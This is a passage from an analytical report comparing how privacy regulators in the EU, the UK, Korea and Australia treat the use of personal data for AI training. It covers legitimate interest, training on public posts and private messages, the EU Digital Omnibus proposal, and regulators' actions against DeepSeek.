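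The PIPC named the authorities of Singapore, the Netherlands and Argentina as participants, along with experts from the OECD and UNESCO. Of the three authorities, only the Dutch one had signed the statement. Song was also due to meet Argentina's authority to discuss AI privacy rules that work across borders. The event may have served as much to interest new authorities in the statement as to follow up with existing signatories. In its announcement, the PIPC mentioned no new commitment and no review of what the twenty signatories had done since Seoul.

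The Global Privacy Assembly held its next annual conference in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026, an obvious occasion for more authorities to sign the statement. Its members again adopted texts on narrower subjects. CNIL's *AI and Education* lists resolutions on agentic AI, privacy-protecting technologies, data protection in anti-money-laundering work, and sharing best practice. The resolution on AI in education, which the CNIL describes in detail, has 11 principles for systems that handle children's data. These require schools and their suppliers to have, among other things, a legal basis, a strictly limited purpose and an assessment of the privacy risks.

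Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) describes the Brussels meeting from the point of view of Guernsey's regulator, a small authority that had just joined the Assembly's executive committee. The regulator led a panel with colleagues from Brazil, East Africa and Korea on regulating effectively in the age of AI, and another on protecting children online. Neither the CNIL nor Guernsey Press mentions the joint statement or a new signatory, and twenty is still the latest known number of signatories.

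## Do the signatories now agree on when personal data may be used to train AI?

The five original signatories mostly agree that developers may train AI on public personal data under certain conditions, and training on private messages would be hard to justify in any of their countries. But they reach these answers through different laws. Developers in France, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Korea can rely on legitimate interest as a legal ground, which Australian law does not have. The commitment on lawful grounds is the easiest of the statement's five commitments for outsiders to test, because each authority has explained its position in guidance or shown it in its cases.

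### The three steps of legitimate interest

When Ireland's DPC asked the EDPB about AI models on 4 September 2024, it said that the national authorities had no harmonised position. The EDPB's reply, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), confirms that a developer may rely on legitimate interest if it passes a three-step test.

The developer first has to state an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real. The board accepts building a chatbot to assist users as an example. The possibility of finding a use for the data later would be too speculative.

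The second step is necessity, which means that using personal data must serve the interest and that the developer must have no less intrusive way of achieving the same thing. Regulators should look closely at the amount of data. For example, a company does not need customers' names if it could train an equally good customer service model on anonymised conversations.

In the third step, the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect. Relevant circumstances, according to the board, include whether the data was public, whether the person has a relationship with the developer, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether the person knows the data is online. If the people's interests and rights outweigh the developer's interest, the developer can try to change the outcome by adding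 safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* mentions an unconditional opt-out, which goes further than the ordinary right to object because a company can sometimes refuse an objection.

Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant, whether by attacking the model directly or by asking it questions. If a developer unlawfully trained a model that still contains personal data, another company that deploys it should have checked where the data came from. If the developer has anonymised the model, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. This gives developers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, so the board tells regulators to ask for documentation and test results.

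The DPC had asked for the opinion "with a view to seeking Europe-wide regulatory harmonisation", according to the EDPB's announcement. IAPP's *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training, DPA discretion* reports that Sunderland welcomed the result on the DPC's behalf. But the harmonisation is incomplete, because the opinion gives authorities the same questions and leaves each authority to answer them case by case. A French and an Irish official could both follow it faithfully and still disagree about the same dataset.

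### The rules in five countries

In June 2025, the CNIL published its recommendations on legitimate interest, a legal ground it considers suitable for much private AI development. For web scraping, it expects developers to decide in advance what they will collect, filter out categories of data they do not need, delete any irrelevant data they still collect, and leave out websites whose owners use technical means to refuse scraping. These instructions are more concrete than the EDPB's, and an engineer could turn most of them into settings for a scraper.

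The ICO is even more definite about the legal ground but less definite about the safeguards. In its December 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, it kept its view that legitimate interest is the only ground available for training generative models on scraped personal data. It also made the necessity step harder by requiring developers to explain why they could not get the data another way, for example by licensing it from publishers that had collected it directly from people. The ICO warned that a developer that is not open about its scraping will struggle with the balancing step, because people cannot exercise their rights over a use they don't know about.

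Britain has since changed its law to let organisations skip the balancing step for some legitimate interests. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists these "recognised" interests, which include preventing crime and responding to emergencies but not training AI.

The DPC has shown its position mainly through its dealings with companies. The High Court case that its officials recalled in Paris concerned X, which had trained its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed in 2024 to stop using the posts in question, and in April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the training. A month later, the DPC let Meta go ahead with training on the public posts of adult users in Europe. Meta had delayed the plan for almost a year at the DPC's request and then improved its notices, made its objection form easier to use and added measures to filter and de-identify the data. In Ireland, then,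 whether a company may train AI on public posts depends on its safeguards.

Korea's Personal Information Protection Act also recognises legitimate interest, but its wording is stricter than the GDPR's. The company's interest must "clearly" take priority over the person's rights, whereas the GDPR requires only that those rights do not override the interest. In July 2024 the PIPC explained how developers could use this ground for publicly available data. Its steps are much the same as the EDPB's: a legitimate purpose, necessity and a balance of interests. The PIPC's August 2025 guidelines on generative AI added that a company that wants to reuse its own customers' data must ask whether training is close enough to the purpose for which it collected the data. If not, it needs another basis, such as fresh consent or the Korean rules that permit research on pseudonymised data.

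Australia's Privacy Act lets an organisation collect personal information that is reasonably necessary for its activities, as long as it does so lawfully and fairly, rather than making it choose from a list of grounds. The organisation may then use the information for the purpose for which it collected it. Any other use generally requires consent, unless the person would reasonably expect it and it is related to the original purpose. For sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion, the organisation generally needs consent even to collect it.

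The OAIC applied these rules to AI training in October 2024. It warned developers not to assume that they may use information just because it is public. If developers are unsure whether people would expect their data to be used for training, the OAIC advised them to seek consent or offer a meaningful opt-out. The Australian test and the legitimate interest test both depend on necessity and people's expectations, but the Australian test does not include a general weighing of the company's interest against the person's. An Australian company therefore cannot argue that the benefits of its model justify using people's data in a way they would not expect.

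Paragraph 5 mentions legitimate interest only as an example of a legal ground, so the Australian commissioner could sign the statement without misdescribing Australian law, which has no such ground. Any understanding she shares with the other signatories must therefore be about factors such as expectations and safeguards rather than the legal ground.

The statement can hardly have caused the similarities between the authorities' positions, because most of them already existed when the authorities signed it. The Korean, Australian and British positions and the EDPB's opinion all date from 2024. The CNIL published its final recommendations four months after Paris, but it had consulted the public on a draft the year before. The statement could in principle have influenced the Korean guidelines of August 2025, though they continue a programme that the PIPC began in 2023.

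### Public posts, then private messages

Suppose a company runs a social network and trains a chatbot on its adult users' public posts. Later it offers an AI agent that can read and answer a user's email and direct messages, and it wants to train its next model on those messages too.

In the EU, the company can probably use the public posts. Building a chatbot is an interest the EDPB accepts, the users have a relationship with the company, and they chose to make the posts public. The company would still have to warn them, let them object and limit the data it uses. People who appear in other users' posts are a harder case, because they may not have an account and so would not see the warning. The answer would be similar in Britain, and also in Korea if the company can show that its interest clearly prevails.

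In Australia, the answer depends on what users expected when they posted. Someone who posted holiday photographs in 2009 did not expect them to train a language model, so the company would be safer with consent or an opt-out. Sensitive information is harder to use, because the OAIC does not treat publication as consent to training. A public post about the user's own depression, for example, is still health information.

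A Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024 that the company trained AI on adults' public posts and had not given Australians the opt-out it offered in Europe. Australia's Privacy Act has no general right to object like the GDPR's. So even when two regulators give developers similar advice, the same company can treat the people they protect quite differently in practice.

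The balance changes for private messages because the people who wrote to a user have not agreed to anything, even if the user has agreed to let the agent read the inbox. An inbox can also contain medical results, confessions and arguments, and few senders would expect a company to train a model on them.

The DPC addressed this case on 4 December 2026, after several weeks of talks with technology companies. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) calls training on private communications "a serious intrusion" for users and non-users and concludes that it "is not compliant with the GDPR". Several companies had planned to train on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private message services, but have now committed not to. Some have also promised not to train on special category data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health data,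 but the DPC is still negotiating this and other issues.

This is the strongest evidence that a signatory will set limits on AI training, and it came before the companies had carried out their plans. But it is a statement, not a formal decision, and no court has tested its conclusion. The DPC does not name the companies, go through the lawful grounds one by one, or discuss whether consent could ever be enough. Consent from the agent's user would presumably not cover the other people in the conversation, which may be why the DPC could be so categorical.

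The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the system of supervision under which the companies dropped their plans. Companies voluntarily discuss new products with DPC staff before launch, outside any formal inquiry, in what the DPC calls a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". The report covers 2021 to 2025 and describes a significant increase in the DPC's dealings with companies over AI, driven partly by generative AI. These discussions are faster than an inquiry, which can take years, but other companies and the public see the result and little of the reasoning.

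Korea's PIPC reached a similar conclusion about private messages in 2021. The start-up Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot Iruda on KakaoTalk conversations from about 600,000 users of its other apps, including one that analysed couples' messages. Its privacy policy mentioned the "development of new services", and the company treated logging in as consent. The PIPC found that users could not have foreseen from those words that their messages would be used to develop a chatbot, and it imposed penalties of about 103 million won.

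The 2026 amendment could make Korea's position more flexible from March 2027, when the PIPC can start approving such reuse. The condition of manifestly low risk that BKL describes would be hard to meet for a commercial chatbot trained on inboxes. The earlier sandbox cases suggest it might be easier to meet for a fraud detector. Korea will therefore have a procedure for allowing reuse that the DPC has ruled out in general terms.

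In Australia, the company would need to show that training is related to the purpose for which it obtained the messages and that people would expect it. This would be close to impossible to show for the user's correspondents, and the company would need their consent to use any health information in the messages. The OAIC would probably agree with the DPC about the result. However, the DPC obtained the commitments as lead regulator for the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and the Paris statement does not extend them to users in Sydney, Seoul or London.

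### A European law that could change the answer

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One provision, Article 88c, would let companies rely on legitimate interest "for training or operating AI systems and models", subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Regulators already accepted this legal basis, so the proposal would mainly write their interpretation into law.

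The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded in a joint opinion in February 2026. Agence Europe (2026) described them as in favour if the law added safeguards, while IAPP's *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* says they saw no need for the clause. These descriptions are compatible, because a regulator that already allows something may consider a law permitting it unnecessary and still want safeguards if legislators insist on one.

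Member states rejected the article in their draft of April 2026 but later changed their minds. Agence Europe had reported the rejection as final in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, the law and economics blog Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued for restoring the article, along with an exception for sensitive data that incidentally ends up in training sets. By September the Irish presidency of the Council had restored the clause as Article 88bis, despite protests from teachers' unions in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

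KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the new text most fully. A company could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing or operating AI, but the balancing step would still apply. People could object whichever lawful ground the company used. A company could not deliberately collect sensitive data for a training set, which could contain only incidental traces of it. If the company found any, it would have to delete them or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

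By contrast, the Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that, under the text, AI companies' profits would typically prevail over people's privacy, even for chats written decades ago. It dismisses the safeguards as duties that apply anyway.

KIberblick's reading of the balancing step is more convincing, because the clause refers to the existing ground in the GDPR, which includes the balance. noyb is largely right about the safeguards. Extending the right to object to processing based on consent or a contract, which it does not currently cover, would add something, but developers who train on scraped data rarely use those grounds. The disagreement matters for the private messages in the example. If the balance remains, the DPC can maintain its position of December 2026, but if courts take the new article to mean that the balance normally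 favours AI development, companies will have an argument for reviving the plans they have just dropped.

The governments' support is also less uniform than suggested by noyb, which counts Germany among the text's supporters. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German objections he describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so Germany may have accepted the AI clause while opposing the package.

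None of this is law yet. Negotiations with the Council can start only after the European Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found Parliament's camps still far apart in October. The lawyer Lokke Moerel, cited by White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, thinks the Commission's original amendments on AI training would create more problems than they solve. Until the institutions agree, the EDPB's three steps remain the best guide for developers in France and Ireland.

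### DeepSeek in early 2025

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular worldwide in January 2025, and several of the authorities had to deal with the company in the weeks around the Paris signing. On 28 January, Italy's Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it used the data for training. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Ireland's DPC also sent questions, and the CNIL announced that it would do the same.

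The European authorities acted separately partly because DeepSeek had no European headquarters. Without a lead regulator for the case, each authority was responsible for its own territory, so Italy's order did not protect anyone in France.

Korea's PIPC sent DeepSeek its own questions at the end of January and said soon afterwards that it had begun consulting the British, French and Irish authorities. On 15 February, four days after the signing, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in Korea on the PIPC's recommendation. The PIPC reported in April that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a Chinese cloud company without users' consent, and had trained on prompts without letting users opt out. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and added an opt-out, and downloads resumed at the end of that month.

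The authorities shared information but made their own decisions, with different results. Italians faced a ban, Koreans got a corrected service after about ten weeks, and the French and Irish authorities were still asking questions when Korea suspended downloads. The EDPB's enlarged task force was a step towards coordination within Europe, but it did not include Korea. The case also provides little evidence about lawful grounds, because the Korean findings on training concerned the missing opt-out, and the most serious problem was the transfer of data abroad.
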